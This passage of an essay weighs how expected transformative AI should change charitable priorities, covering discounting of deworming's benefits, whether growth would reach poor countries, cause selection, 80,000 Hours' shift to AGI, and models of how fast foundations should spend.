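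If twenty years passed and nothing happened, the planner would be 88% confident that the hazard is zero, because the chance of such a long wait under a 10% hazard is only 14%. The expected hazard would have fallen from 5% a year to 1.2%. A planner who is unsure of the hazard should therefore discount distant years at a lower rate than near ones.

This can change decisions such as the imaginary health foundation's choice between nets that prevent 20,000 deaths soon and a vaccine that prevents 120,000 much later. If the hazard is known, the vaccine is better up to a hazard of about 8% a year. At 10%, the nets prevent about 17,000 deaths that would otherwise have happened, and the vaccine about 11,000. But if the hazard has an even chance of being 10% or zero, the vaccine prevents about 66,000 on average and the nets fewer than 19,000. The foundation would need to be very confident that the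 hazard is high to give up on the vaccine.

Delaney made a similar point about the ordinary discount rate in a companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*. If the right rate might be lower or higher than 4%, deworming could gain more value from a lower rate than it could lose from a higher one. Replacing the single figure with a range could raise deworming's estimated value by more than 10%. The adjustments in Delaney's two posts change that value in opposite directions, but with short timelines the reduction is much larger than the increase.

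A planner who has probabilities for different transition dates doesn't need to assume a constant hazard. If deworming lost all its value as soon as the transition started, it would be worth about 8.1 times the annual gain under the starting split of transition dates. That is 44% below the original 14.5, a large cut but much smaller than the 84% from assuming a 10% hazard with certainty.

### Superseded, destroyed or amplified

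So far, the calculation treats every benefit as worthless after the transition. But a benefit could become less important because people are rich, vanish because they are dead, or become more valuable than anyone expected. To allow for all three, let v be the share of a benefit's value that remains after the transition:

value today = benefit × exp(−rt) × [exp(−ht) + v × (1 − exp(−ht))]

If v is 0, this is the original discount. If v is 1, the transition makes no difference, and if v is above 1, it makes the benefit more valuable.

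If everyone in rural Kenya became many times richer, the 1.4% income gain from deworming would improve their welfare less, though it would still help. How much less depends on γ, which also appears in the formula for interest rates. When incomes multiply by m, a fixed percentage gain is worth m^(1−γ) times as much as before. GiveWell used 1.59 for γ when setting its discount rate. With that value, ten years of growth at 30% would multiply incomes by 14 and reduce the deworming gain to about a fifth of its original value, while ten years at 7% would reduce it to two-thirds.

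These figures depend heavily on γ. GiveWell used 1 elsewhere in the same models, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities pointed out in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*. With γ at 1, a percentage gain is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, so growth alone would never make deworming obsolete. It also matters whether deworming adds a percentage or a fixed sum to income. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports the criticism that discounting percentage gains at 4% amounts to discounting fixed sums at more than 7%, because a fixed sum becomes a smaller share of income as people get richer. If AI did all the paid work, better health would not raise anyone's wages, whatever the value of γ.

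A catastrophe would destroy the benefits of nearly every programme. Joshi objected that GiveWell allowed for catastrophe when it valued later income but not when it valued saved lives, even though a child saved today would also lose out if everyone died five years later. The discount for catastrophe is very different in size from the one for general wealth. SoGive's rough estimate for all disruptive events was 2.3% a year. AI contributed only 0.1 percentage points of that, because SoGive counted only extinction caused by AI and assumed a 10% chance of it this century. Delaney's 3.8% was the yearly chance of transformative AI, good or bad, so using it for everything fails to distinguish AI that ends poverty from AI that ends humanity.

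The transition could make saving a life more valuable, because a child saved from malaria at three might share in later growth for decades. Michael St Jules, commenting on Delaney's post, argued that funders should therefore discount life-saving programmes only for the risk of catastrophe and the small chance that new technology would have saved the child before the donated bed net did. Delaney agreed, adding that even a small chance of much longer lives might raise the life expectancy of someone alive today above 100 years.

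The gain need not be so dramatic. Suppose a net saves a three-year-old who can normally expect to live 60 more years. There is a 10% chance that a catastrophe kills everyone in 20 years, a 30% chance that better medicine lets the child live 87 more years, and a 60% chance that nothing changes. The child's expected remaining life is then 2 + 26 + 36, or about 64 years. The transition therefore makes saving the child slightly more valuable on these numbers, while it makes deworming less valuable.

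Some people go further and look for ways to keep patients alive until AI can cure them. A comment on *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* mentions HIV treatment that would cost too much over a lifetime but might be worth buying for a year. A clinic would need to be very sure when the cure would arrive, and that its patients could get it, before choosing treatments on this basis. If the cure came ten years late, the patients might have no treatment in the meantime.

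### Whether growth would reach the poor

Rising wealth makes deworming less valuable only if it reaches the people deworming helps. In a forum discussion titled *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people working on global health*, one participant expected programmes like deworming to become much less attractive if advanced AI arrived soon. Another replied that the timing depends on when AI improves life for the people these programmes serve, which could be long after anyone builds it. The first thought the industrial revolution had done more than any health programme to reduce poverty in poor countries, and the second agreed that it had helped but said it had taken a long time.

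The historical record supports the second participant on speed. Income per person in the tropics fell from roughly 70% of the level in temperate countries in 1820 to 25% in 1992, according to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). Temperate countries were growing rapidly, so tropical countries could fall behind without getting poorer. Still, the widening gap means that a person in the tropics could live through most of the largest economic transformation in history and gain little from it.

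Rethink Priorities considers three explanations from development economics for what holds poor countries back, and asks whether AI would help. One is geography, including disease, heat and poor soils. AI looks most promising here, because many of these problems come partly from missing knowledge. Neglected tropical diseases cause around 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending, so cheaper drug discovery could do a lot of good. Yet a new diagnostic test still needs health workers and a supply chain, and drug companies will still prefer patients who can pay.

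A second explanation is bad government. AI could help an honest tax authority catch fraud, but it could also help a dictator watch opponents cheaply. Rulers have often improved schools and infrastructure because they needed a productive workforce, and automation would weaken that motive. Rising demand for the minerals used in computing could enrich the same rulers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply but is still among the poorest countries.

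The third explanation is that it is hard to move from farming into better-paid work. Most countries that caught up with rich ones did so by using cheap labour to make goods for export. If robots make the same goods at the same cost in Ohio, a company has less reason to build a factory in Ethiopia. AI also threatens jobs in call centres and basic programming, which had looked like an alternative.

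Rethink Priorities concludes that the optimistic view holds only if geography is the main obstacle, AI does not make governments much worse, and the export route stays open or has a good replacement. It doubts all three conditions and expects real but partial gains in health and farming, with most of the productivity gains going to countries that are already rich.

This is a good argument against assuming that growth will spread by itself, but it is weaker for the most extreme transitions. Rethink Priorities deliberately leaves superintelligence aside and mainly discusses how poor countries can earn more. With explosive growth, gifts could matter more than exports. Suppose a rich country has an income of $60,000 per person and gives away 0.5%, or $300. After ten years of growth at 30% a year, the same share would be about $4,100 per person. Rich countries could then end extreme poverty without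 much sacrifice, but their voters and governments might not want to, and poor countries that had lost their exports would have little to bargain with.

If the poor saw no benefit until ten years after the transition began, deworming would be worth about 10.5 times the annual gain under the starting split, instead of 8.1 times. If growth never reached them, deworming would be worth close to the full 14.5 times. Existing poverty programmes therefore keep the most value when the outlook for poor countries is bad, unless the expected harm is a catastrophe that would kill the people they help.

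### Preparing for different outcomes

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving invited applications for work on how transformative AI might affect the health and incomes of the world's poor. It acknowledges in its *Request for Proposals* that the vast majority of its own work on health, science and growth doesn't focus on that possibility. The document describes four scenarios, which could overlap. Each would change what limits progress, and therefore what a funder should pay for.

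| Scenario | What limits progress | Work that gains value |
|---|---|---|
| AI compresses decades of biomedical progress into a few years | Approval and distribution of treatments | Faster regulators, fair access to new drugs |
| AI speeds up drug design much more than testing | Laboratories, trials and factories | Trial sites, better health data |
| Explosive growth | Sharing the gains | Plans and political support for more aid |
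| AI takes away export jobs | Lost work and tax revenue | New tax systems, income support, other routes to growth |

Clinical-trial capacity is the clearest example of an investment that takes years to build and that the transition could make more valuable. A country needs trained staff, laboratories and competent regulators before it can test drugs, and it can't assemble them quickly when the drugs appear. Suppose a network of trial sites is worth $2 million a year in normal times and $20 million a year once AI is producing many promising drugs. If there is a 30% chance that AI is doing so by year ten, the network's expected value that year is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20, or $7.4 million. The ordinary obsolescence discount would cut the $2 million to $1.4 million.

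Trial sites could still prove a poor investment. Regulators might accept simulations in place of many trials, or companies might run their trials in rich countries and ignore tropical diseases. A network that also tests ordinary vaccines in the meantime would lose less if either happened.

If AI takes away export jobs, very different work is needed. Coefficient Giving suggests studying how countries with weak administrations could raise money when taxes on wages bring in less, and tracking AI's effects on outsourcing jobs every quarter. It would also consider a team inside a government to redesign cash transfers for people who lose work. This work could be valuable even without explosive growth, since AI could automate call centres without it. Rethink Priorities adds that funders should look for demonstrated political will before paying for AI tools in government, because a government can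 install an auditing system and never act on what it finds.

*Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) excludes ordinary projects that use AI to deliver health care or education, which Coefficient Giving will continue to fund through its usual grants, and extinction risks, which belong to a separate fund. Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million on the new work, a small sum compared with the allocation it announced a month later in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Starting small seems reasonable, because nobody yet knows which preparations will work, and most of the people who could carry them out don't yet have organisations to do it in.

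### Which programmes rise and fall

In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, Tristan Cook divides programmes into fast ones, such as pain relief, whose benefits end almost at once, and slow ones, such as education, which pay off for many years. Cook argues that if AGI is likely to arrive sooner, funders should move some money from slow programmes to fast ones. This is right for slow programmes that AI would supersede, but a slow programme can become more valuable if the transition to AGI would make its results more useful.

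| Programme | If growth reaches the poor quickly | If growth stays in rich countries | Change in priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming for later income | Loses much of its value | Keeps most of its value | Falls |
| Bed nets and vitamin A for young children | Saved lives may be longer and better | Keep their value | Rise compared with deworming |
| Cash transfers | Lose a little, since people spend much of the money soon | Keep their value | Little change |
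| Training for call centres and basic coding | AI does the work | AI does the work | Falls |
| Trial sites and drug regulators | Help new treatments reach patients | Still useful for local diseases | Rise |
| Tax reform and income support | Less necessary | Much more necessary | Rise |

A programme can fall in priority and still be worth funding. If the benefits of deworming are worth 8.1 times the annual gain, the programme has lost 44% of its value. A deworming charity that used to be 13.5 times as cost-effective as cash transfers would now be about 7.5 times as cost-effective, assuming cash transfers lost none of their value. A funder that requires programmes to be at least ten times as cost-effective as cash would stop funding the charity, while one that requires five times would continue. If growth took ten years to reach the poor, the charity would be nearly 10 times as cost-effective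 as cash. That is so close to the first funder's threshold that uncertainty about one Kenyan trial would matter more to the decision than uncertainty about AI.

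## Deciding which problems still need human work now

Some people who expect transformative AI soon think work on anything except AI has become pointless, so they don't reassess other programmes one by one. Some say AI might solve the other problems, others that it might kill everyone affected by them, and others that it might change the world so much that today's plans are useless.

### Whether AI makes other causes pointless

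AI is aligned if it pursues the goals people meant to give it. Aligned AI far more capable than people might end malaria or prevent pandemics more cheaply than any charity could, which would seem to make today's work on these problems a waste.

Even if AI ended malaria in five years, bed nets would still protect children until then. The argument for leaving problems to future AI also applies to AI safety, since very capable AI might do safety research better than people can. AI safety researchers can fairly reply that someone has to align the first such system before it can help. But other problems may also need human work before AI can help with them.

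Anyone who expects AI to solve a problem should be able to explain how, because many obstacles have little to do with a lack of intelligence. HIV treatment works very well, but American political decisions have cut much of the funding and many of the services that delivered it, which a better drug wouldn't have prevented. If aligned AI obeys the law, it will also have to wait for the same regulators as everyone else.

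Research is easier to leave to AI than advocacy or distribution is. But someone may still have to collect the data, and AI may not resolve ethical questions, which clever people have argued about for thousands of years without settling much.

Misaligned AI might instead kill everyone, in which case nothing else would have lasting value. A nuclear war could have much the same effect, but few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a one in ten chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and a one in a thousand chance that nuclear weapons will. That difference is a good reason to work on AI, but a 10% risk of catastrophe reduces the expected value of other work by at most a tenth. A malaria charity would become worthless only if the catastrophe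 were almost certain and came before its bed nets could do any good.

Some AI disasters would leave people alive, perhaps under a permanent dictatorship. Work that protects democracy becomes more valuable if such a disaster is likely.

A charity that stops work, planning to build up its resources and make new plans after the transition, will lose people. Its malaria specialists will find other jobs, and there may be nobody left who can use the new tools when they arrive. Waiting might still be best if nobody can predict which problems and methods will matter after the transition, but much of what people know now, such as how patients decide whether to trust a clinic, will probably still be true then.

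Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to change course, because a charity that can't tell whether AI will help or hurt its plan has no better plan to switch to. If it can predict the effect, it should act on that prediction, for example by no longer training people for call centres if it expects AI to do those jobs. AI safety researchers could equally say that future systems and laws will make some of their work obsolete, but it would make little sense for them to wait.

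All three arguments treat the transition as a single event that everything else depends on. The philosopher Bertrand Russell took a similar view of nuclear weapons in 1951, when he predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation in ruins or the whole world under one government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter. AI could still prove more disruptive than nuclear weapons, but basing every priority on that possibility would be a mistake.

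### The case that AI work is simply better

A much better argument for working on AI is that AI safety could do more good per dollar than bed nets even if bed nets keep all their value, because so much depends on how the AI transition goes. The objections so far don't answer this argument, since they show only that other work keeps much of its value.

The comparison depends on how much an extra dollar can change, and on whose lives count. A commenter on the forum announcement *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* suggested that campaigns to pause AI might buy the world an extra year for a few billion dollars. That would be about $1 per year of healthy life, which nothing in global health could match.

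But this price assumes that everyone would otherwise die and that the campaign would certainly succeed. Suppose the campaign costs $8 billion, or about a dollar for each person alive. If the chance of extinction without a pause is 10%, the price rises to $10 per year of life. If the campaign also has only a 1% chance of success, the price is $1,000. The imaginary health foundation's nets prevent a death for $5,000, or about $83 per year of life if the child lives another 60 years. The campaign would need a 12% chance of success to match the nets.

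All of this counts only people who are alive now. Anyone who also counts future generations will put a vastly higher value on preventing extinction, so even a tiny chance of success could justify the work. Another commenter argued that existential risk is probably the top priority only for people who accept longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most) or something like it. An 80,000 Hours staff member disagreed, because the risks from AI seemed high enough to justify the priority without extreme views, but accepted that prioritizing existential risk may require some concern for future people.

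So a funder could reasonably choose either cause, but it shouldn't choose AI in the belief that everything else has lost its value. Its old programmes are still valuable, though that alone isn't enough reason to keep them, because a programme that keeps 90% of its value may still be much worse than the best alternative.

### Sorting problems by what holds them back

A funder that stays in its own field still has to decide which parts of its work to leave to AI. It can start by identifying the obstacles to success, which may be in innovation, culture, politics or economics. Most problems involve more than one of these. If AI had an 80% chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles, it would have only a 41% chance of solving the whole problem.

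The funder should then ask whether its opponents will gain from AI too. If both sides use AI, human effort may still decide who wins. The funder should also ask how soon the work will produce results, because AI is more likely to overtake slow work.

| | New malaria drugs | Preventing nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | A major obstacle, and AI could help a lot | AI could help to verify treaties, but also to build new weapons |
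| Economics | Most patients are poor, so companies expect little profit | Faster industrial growth could make arsenals cheaper to build |
| Politics | Regulators and aid budgets affect who gets the drugs | The main obstacle |
| Culture | Patients must trust the treatment and finish it | Fear and mistrust between countries |
| Opponents who gain from AI | Almost none | Rival governments and their armed forces |
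| Time to pay off | Years for a new drug, much less for supplying an existing one | Soon for better crisis communication, decades for large cuts in arsenals |

If AI is likely to transform drug discovery soon, it makes sense to leave much of the search for new malaria drugs to AI. AI is good at searching huge numbers of possible molecules, and no group lobbies against ending malaria. But people would still have to test the drugs, pay for them and get them to villages, so a funder could move money from early drug discovery to that work.

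AI is much less likely to solve the problem of nuclear war, and could easily make it worse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with effective missile defence could attack without fear of retaliation. So its rivals might strike before the defence was ready. Rapid industrial growth could also let countries build arsenals far larger than today's.

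Faster technological change would also leave leaders less time to think. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision.

One commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* would give less priority to large cuts in arsenals, which take too long, and more to lowering the risk of war and helping the world survive one. For pandemics, the commenter prefers early warning and plans for rapid recovery to the wide adoption of germ-killing ultraviolet lights, which MacAskill and Moorhouse want installed as soon as possible. A funder that expects the AI transition in five years might side with the commenter,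 but one that expects it in fifteen could finish many of the installations in time.

This way of sorting problems is rough, partly because people are bad at predicting what AI will be able to do. For example, culture may be less of an obstacle than it looks. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 cut people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. If AI can change minds that easily, it could help a vaccination campaign or its opponents equally well.

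### Problems that can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should act early on a problem if it will arrive before AI that is capable and trusted enough to solve it, or if a solution is possible now but won't be later. Political problems don't automatically meet this test, because AI might eventually be good at politics and diplomacy too. Manual searches for new drugs fail it, since AI that speeds up drug discovery would soon find far more. Nanotechnology mostly fails too, because it will probably come late, though MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to become experts in it.

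They apply the test to what they call grand challenges, the difficult decisions the world would face if a century of technical progress happened in a decade. These include AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, the lock-in of bad values, the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings, the ownership of resources in space, and AI's effects on how people reason. They warn that the list is incomplete, since people in 1925 could not have foreseen most of the next century's problems.

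Solutions can become impossible for several reasons. Early rules set precedents, and the laws on autonomous weapons that governments are negotiating now may do so. Treaties take years to agree; politicians and chief executives also usually hold office for years, so the people in charge during the transition may already have their jobs when it begins. AI researchers can currently pressure a company by refusing to work for it, but they will lose most of that power once AI does their research.

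Lock-in makes all of this more urgent. The harm from a bad government decision may last only a few years if successors can reverse it, but it could last as long as civilisation does if nobody ever can. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might desert them, and on successors who might change course. AI could remove both limits, because a ruler could keep copying the same loyal system for centuries.

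#### Agreements to share power

Power could become concentrated well before AI is capable enough to prevent it. A takeover is easier for AI systems helping people who already have money, soldiers or an official position than for AI systems acting alone. If a small group seized power this way, more capable AI could not later restore the balance, because the group would control it.

Countries and factions therefore have to agree on limits while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), the winner will control everything, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Suppose also that each country values a share of the world's power and resources at the square root of that share, so the first fifth matters much more than the last.

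Without an agreement, the race is worth 0.8 to the leader and 0.2 to its rival. A guaranteed 80–20 split is worth √0.8, or 0.89, to the leader and √0.2, or 0.45, to its rival, so both should sign. Once the leader has won, keeping everything is worth 1 and sharing is worth 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree. The leader would reject the 80–20 split even before winning if its chance of winning rose to 95%, and its rival would then have to accept a smaller share to get a deal.

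The same reasoning applies inside a country. Nearly all Americans might now support rules that stop any small group from taking control of the government, but anyone who later expects to belong to such a group will oppose the rules.

The weak point is enforcement, because a winner with overwhelming power could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very hard, though they hope AI could help. A ruler who valued the last fifth as much as the first would gain nothing by signing, and one who cared above all about total control would refuse. Still, negotiations might produce inspections or limits on military AI that made it harder to seize power, even if the promise to share everything failed.

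#### Property in space

Resources in space are a clear example of how a chance to act can disappear early. Almost all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth, and asteroids contain large amounts of materials that are scarce here. If robots could build mines and factories in space, the first country to claim these resources might come to dominate the others without attacking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land, despite several changes of regime.

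Settlement beyond the solar system could be even harder to undo. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first might keep it indefinitely.

Few people work on space law, and the rules that countries adopt for asteroid mining could set a precedent for much larger claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to reach major new agreements by around 2027. The last important agreement has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any changes. Among other things, they suggest that countries agree now on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Governments might accept this easily today because they have nothing to give up yet.

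A country strong enough to ignore the treaty could do so, but it would be openly breaking the law, and other countries might be more willing to stop it while they still could. The case depends on an industry that may be many decades away. It justifies having a few specialists work on space law, but not a health foundation moving into the field.

Early action can also lock in mistakes. Legal rights for AI systems might prevent cruelty on an enormous scale, but they could also help those systems gain power over people. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore prioritize research on which rights would be desirable over campaigning for as many as possible. When people understand a problem this poorly, a temporary rule or one with a set review date is safer than a permanent one.

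### Three proposals for changing course

People in effective altruism disagree about how much to change their work. Häberli made the most modest proposal in *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (January 2025), asking people in every cause to assume that AI will probably reshape the world within 10–15 years and to check whether their projects would survive that. They wouldn't have to work on AI safety or believe in superintelligence.

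This is sensible, but hard for a small charity to do alone. One commenter objected that people who work in global health can't predict how the whole world will change, so they need someone to give them detailed models of the transition. Another, a first-year university student, put the chance of AI that can do AI research at 25% by 2040 and 50% by 2060. The student was willing to lose a quarter of their potential impact by planning for a late arrival, rather than rush into AI safety and have only shallow skills if AI came late. That choice is reasonable for someone with those timelines and no useful experience yet, but it would be harder to defend for a policy expert.

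In October 2025 MacAskill proposed a larger change, in which effective altruism would help make the whole AI transition go well. The movement would add causes such as AI welfare, AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion and space governance, while continuing its work on health, animals, AI safety and pandemics. He called this a "third way", as an alternative to letting the movement fade away or returning it to its original causes. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement work mainly on the newer causes for now, rising to 30% or more.

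Part of his argument is that these causes are far more neglected than AI safety. Someone starting in technical safety research at certain companies could earn around $1 million a year, including shares, while a public campaigner earns much less and receives more abuse. He also thinks the newer causes suit students. A 20-year-old who joined a university group in 2025 and needed three years of training would start work in 2028, which might be too late for technical safety but not for questions about AI rights or political power.

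MacAskill admits he is unusually enthusiastic about these causes, and that his argument will look weak to anyone who thinks AI takeover very likely. The newer fields also have few organisations that could employ people, so he expects most interested people to do something else first and switch later. This gives funders a reason to pay for research and a few new organisations before encouraging hundreds of people to change careers.

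Nick Laing objected that MacAskill was judging the movement too much by its ideas and too little by what it gets done. GiveWell, for example, had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Laing also warned against moving people on to new causes too quickly, because they would give up skills and influence that took years to build. MacAskill replied that doing a lot of good is not the same as doing the most good, and that movements often get stuck on old priorities, as environmentalists did when they opposed nuclear power. Both points can be right, since a skilled malaria programme manager may do best to stay even if a new graduate should choose something else.

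80,000 Hours made the most drastic change when it decided to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that the organisation considered AGI by 2030 plausible and saw a chance to influence it before laws and norms were set. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online and continued to list some jobs unrelated to AI. It called the decision a bet that might fail, and said it still didn't think everyone should work on AI.

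Many regular readers were unhappy. In the comments on *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, some worried about the audience 80,000 Hours might lose. One commenter pointed out that existential risk is not the top cause of most people in effective altruism, and that about 30% of people in the movement say they wouldn't have joined if it had not focused on their top cause. Another wanted a separate organisation for AI, because no new group could quickly replace a careers service that people had trusted for thirteen years. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that their time was limited and the existing site didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was.

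Others objected to how 80,000 Hours made the decision. *80000 hours pivots to ai and how ea should handle community* accepts that the change may be justified but criticises the lack of transparency and consultation. The forum user untanglerfish wanted a public promise to return to a broader focus if AI progress slowed. Another complaint was that the organisation was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal. That is true, but they need to review that goal regularly, especially when they have hired staff to pursue it.

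Criticism also comes from outside the movement. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the present effects of AI, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. It argues that extreme scenarios distract people from governing the highly capable models that already exist.

80,000 Hours later reported that the change had gone well internally and increased energy and excitement. This is weak evidence that the change does more good, since staff who believe in a new mission will be excited about it. The recent evidence of faster progress at Anthropic is a better argument for the change, because it makes AGI by 2030 look more likely than it did in March 2025.

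Other organisations shouldn't simply copy 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and already knew the field, whereas a health charity would have to start from nothing. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, its move also leaves careers in other fields more neglected, so the next group to offer good advice on them may do more good than it could have before.

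## Setting the pace of spending

A funder that has chosen its causes still has to decide how much to spend this year and how much to keep. The imaginary health foundation could pay out $30 million a year forever, or use up its $600 million in five years at about $139 million a year. The right pace depends on how much good a dollar will do later, which is much harder to predict if transformative AI might arrive in the meantime.

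### The case for waiting

Patient philanthropy means investing money now to give away more later, perhaps decades from now. Its best-known advocate is the economist Philip Trammell. Invested money grows, and funders learn more about what works, so a foundation that waits may do more good with the same original gift.

How much more good a gift does if it is invested first depends partly on whether the money grows faster than the incomes of the people it is meant to help. According to *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, shares around the world have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the last 125 years, while incomes at the top of the world's poorest tenth have grown by 2.62% a year over the last 35. If a gift's value depends on its size relative to the recipient's income, a gift that stays invested does about 2.5% more good for each year of waiting, or 28% more after ten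 years. That calculation sets γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, at 1. GiveWell has sometimes set it at 1.59, which would reduce the advantage to about 1% a year.

There is some evidence that funders learn. A reply under the post notes that in 2015 GiveWell recommended three charities that it thought were 5–10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and by 2018 it had seven at 5–15 times. But another commenter worries that other donors will fund the best programmes first, so a patient donor will lose both the chance to fund them and the years of benefit they would have brought.

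Another objection, from Bouchard's *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), is that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a family would rather spend a cash gift on a roof than invest it, a donor needs a good reason to make the opposite choice for them. This is a strong objection to delaying cash transfers, but a weaker one to saving for a vaccine, which no family could fund alone.

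Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, starts from a standard formula for how fast a household should spend its savings. It also works for a funder that is alone in its field. Rearranged, it is

share of the fund to spend each year = r + (δ − r) / γ

where r is the return on investments and δ is the rate at which good done later counts for less. A planner can include in δ the hazard rate, here the yearly chance that money becomes useless. In this formula γ measures how quickly returns fall as the funder spends more in the same year. At 0.5, four times the spending does twice as much good. At 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and at 2 the returns fall faster still. The table assumes that investments earn 5% and that δ consists only of the hazard.

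| Yearly chance that money becomes useless | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Wait | Wait | 2.5% |
| 2% | Wait | 2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |

"Wait" means that the formula gives no best schedule, because waiting another year always looks better. When the hazard equals the investment return, the funder should spend exactly what it earns. When the hazard is higher, it should start spending down its capital, fastest where large grants do nearly as much good per dollar as small ones.

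Under the starting split of transition dates, there is a 37% chance of a transition before 2040, or about 3.6% a year. If γ is 1 and the transition would make all the health foundation's work unnecessary, the foundation should spend 3.6% of its assets a year, which is less than it earns. If its programmes also become 2.6% less valuable each year because poor people's incomes are rising, it should spend 6.2%, or about $37 million in the first year, which is more than $30 million but far less than $139 million.

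A funder deciding how fast to spend should consider how much other funders are likely to spend, and when. Trammell shows that when a patient and an impatient funder support the same cause, in the simplest cases the patient one should spend nothing at first and the impatient one should spend nothing later. From the patient funder's point of view, the impatient one is already spending too much too early. Donors do differ in patience. In a survey of effective altruists that Trammell cites, 44% of the 377 respondents did not discount benefits merely for being in the future, and 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more.

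### How the transition pushes both ways

A patient gift could be wasted if a catastrophe happens or if people become too rich to need help, just as the late benefits of deworming could be. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* mentions both dangers.

*Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), by a biologist who donates to charity, concludes that both are reasons to give quickly if superintelligence is coming soon.

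Caleb Maresca replied that the outcome could lie between these extremes. If AI does nearly all the work, wages could collapse while investments soar, leaving billions of people in need and anyone with savings much better able to help them. Animals might also still need help even if people are rich. Tristan Cook thought money would more likely stop being useful, either because humanity had gone extinct or because the world had become too strange for ordinary wealth to matter. Jackson Wagner expected a period in between, when AI is transforming society but people can still influence the result. Donors would then have more money and know better what to fund, but everyone else would have the same advantages.

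A two-period example shows how much these possibilities matter. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a study of how researchers value grants, considers a researcher who divides money between now and later, where the value produced in each period is the square root of the money spent. If value produced later counts δ times as much as value produced now, the best share to spend now is

1 / (1 + δ²)

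Suppose the health foundation can spend now or in ten years. At 5% a year, its money grows 1.63-fold by then, so without a transition δ is √1.63, or 1.28. A 30% chance of a transition that makes money useless multiplies δ by 0.7. If instead, in half of those cases, the need remains and the transition makes the foundation's investments ten times as large as they would otherwise be, δ is 0.7 × 1.28 + 0.15 × √16.3, or 1.50.

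| What might happen within ten years | Share to spend now | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| No transition | 38% | $228 million |
| 30% chance of a transition that makes money useless | 56% | $334 million |
| 30% chance of a transition, but half the time the need remains and investments grow tenfold | 31% | $185 million |

The last two rows have the same chance of a transition, but the foundation should speed up in one and slow down in the other. The two effects cancel if investments grow fourfold instead of tenfold. So a shorter timeline alone isn't enough reason for a health funder to spend faster. The funder also has to judge whether the poor would share in the growth, and whether its own investments would.

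### Two models of spending on AI safety

The argument for spending quickly is simpler for AI safety, because research is no use if it comes after the dangerous system. Estimates of how fast donors should spend range from 1% to 35% a year.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) models donors who share one fund and don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Once per decade, they decide how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. In the model, everyone dies if AGI arrives before the donors have funded enough research. Otherwise, humanity survives and the donors can spend the remaining money on other good things.

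If the median date for AGI is 2050, the donors should spend at most about 3% of the fund a year. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. Even if the median is ten years away, they should spend only 5% a year in the first decade, and 1–2% a year afterwards if AGI still hasn't arrived.

These rates are low partly because the model assigns value to the money left over. In Dickens's earlier version, which counted only survival, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes the whole fund at once. A commenter, William Kiely, preferred that version because the size of a charitable fund matters very little compared with whether humanity survives. Dickens used the new version as a harder test of whether shorter timelines still call for faster spending when donors have other uses for their money, without claiming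 that it was more realistic. Shorter timelines still called for faster spending. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction should therefore treat 5% as too low.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a single funder whose only goal is to make AI safe. The funder buys safety research and influence over the people who build AI. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much research, and doubling spending on influence produces only 1.15 times as much influence. Influence loses half its value in under three years, and competition eventually makes it fifty times as expensive as it was in 2015. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last efforts add little to it and the middle ones add a lot.

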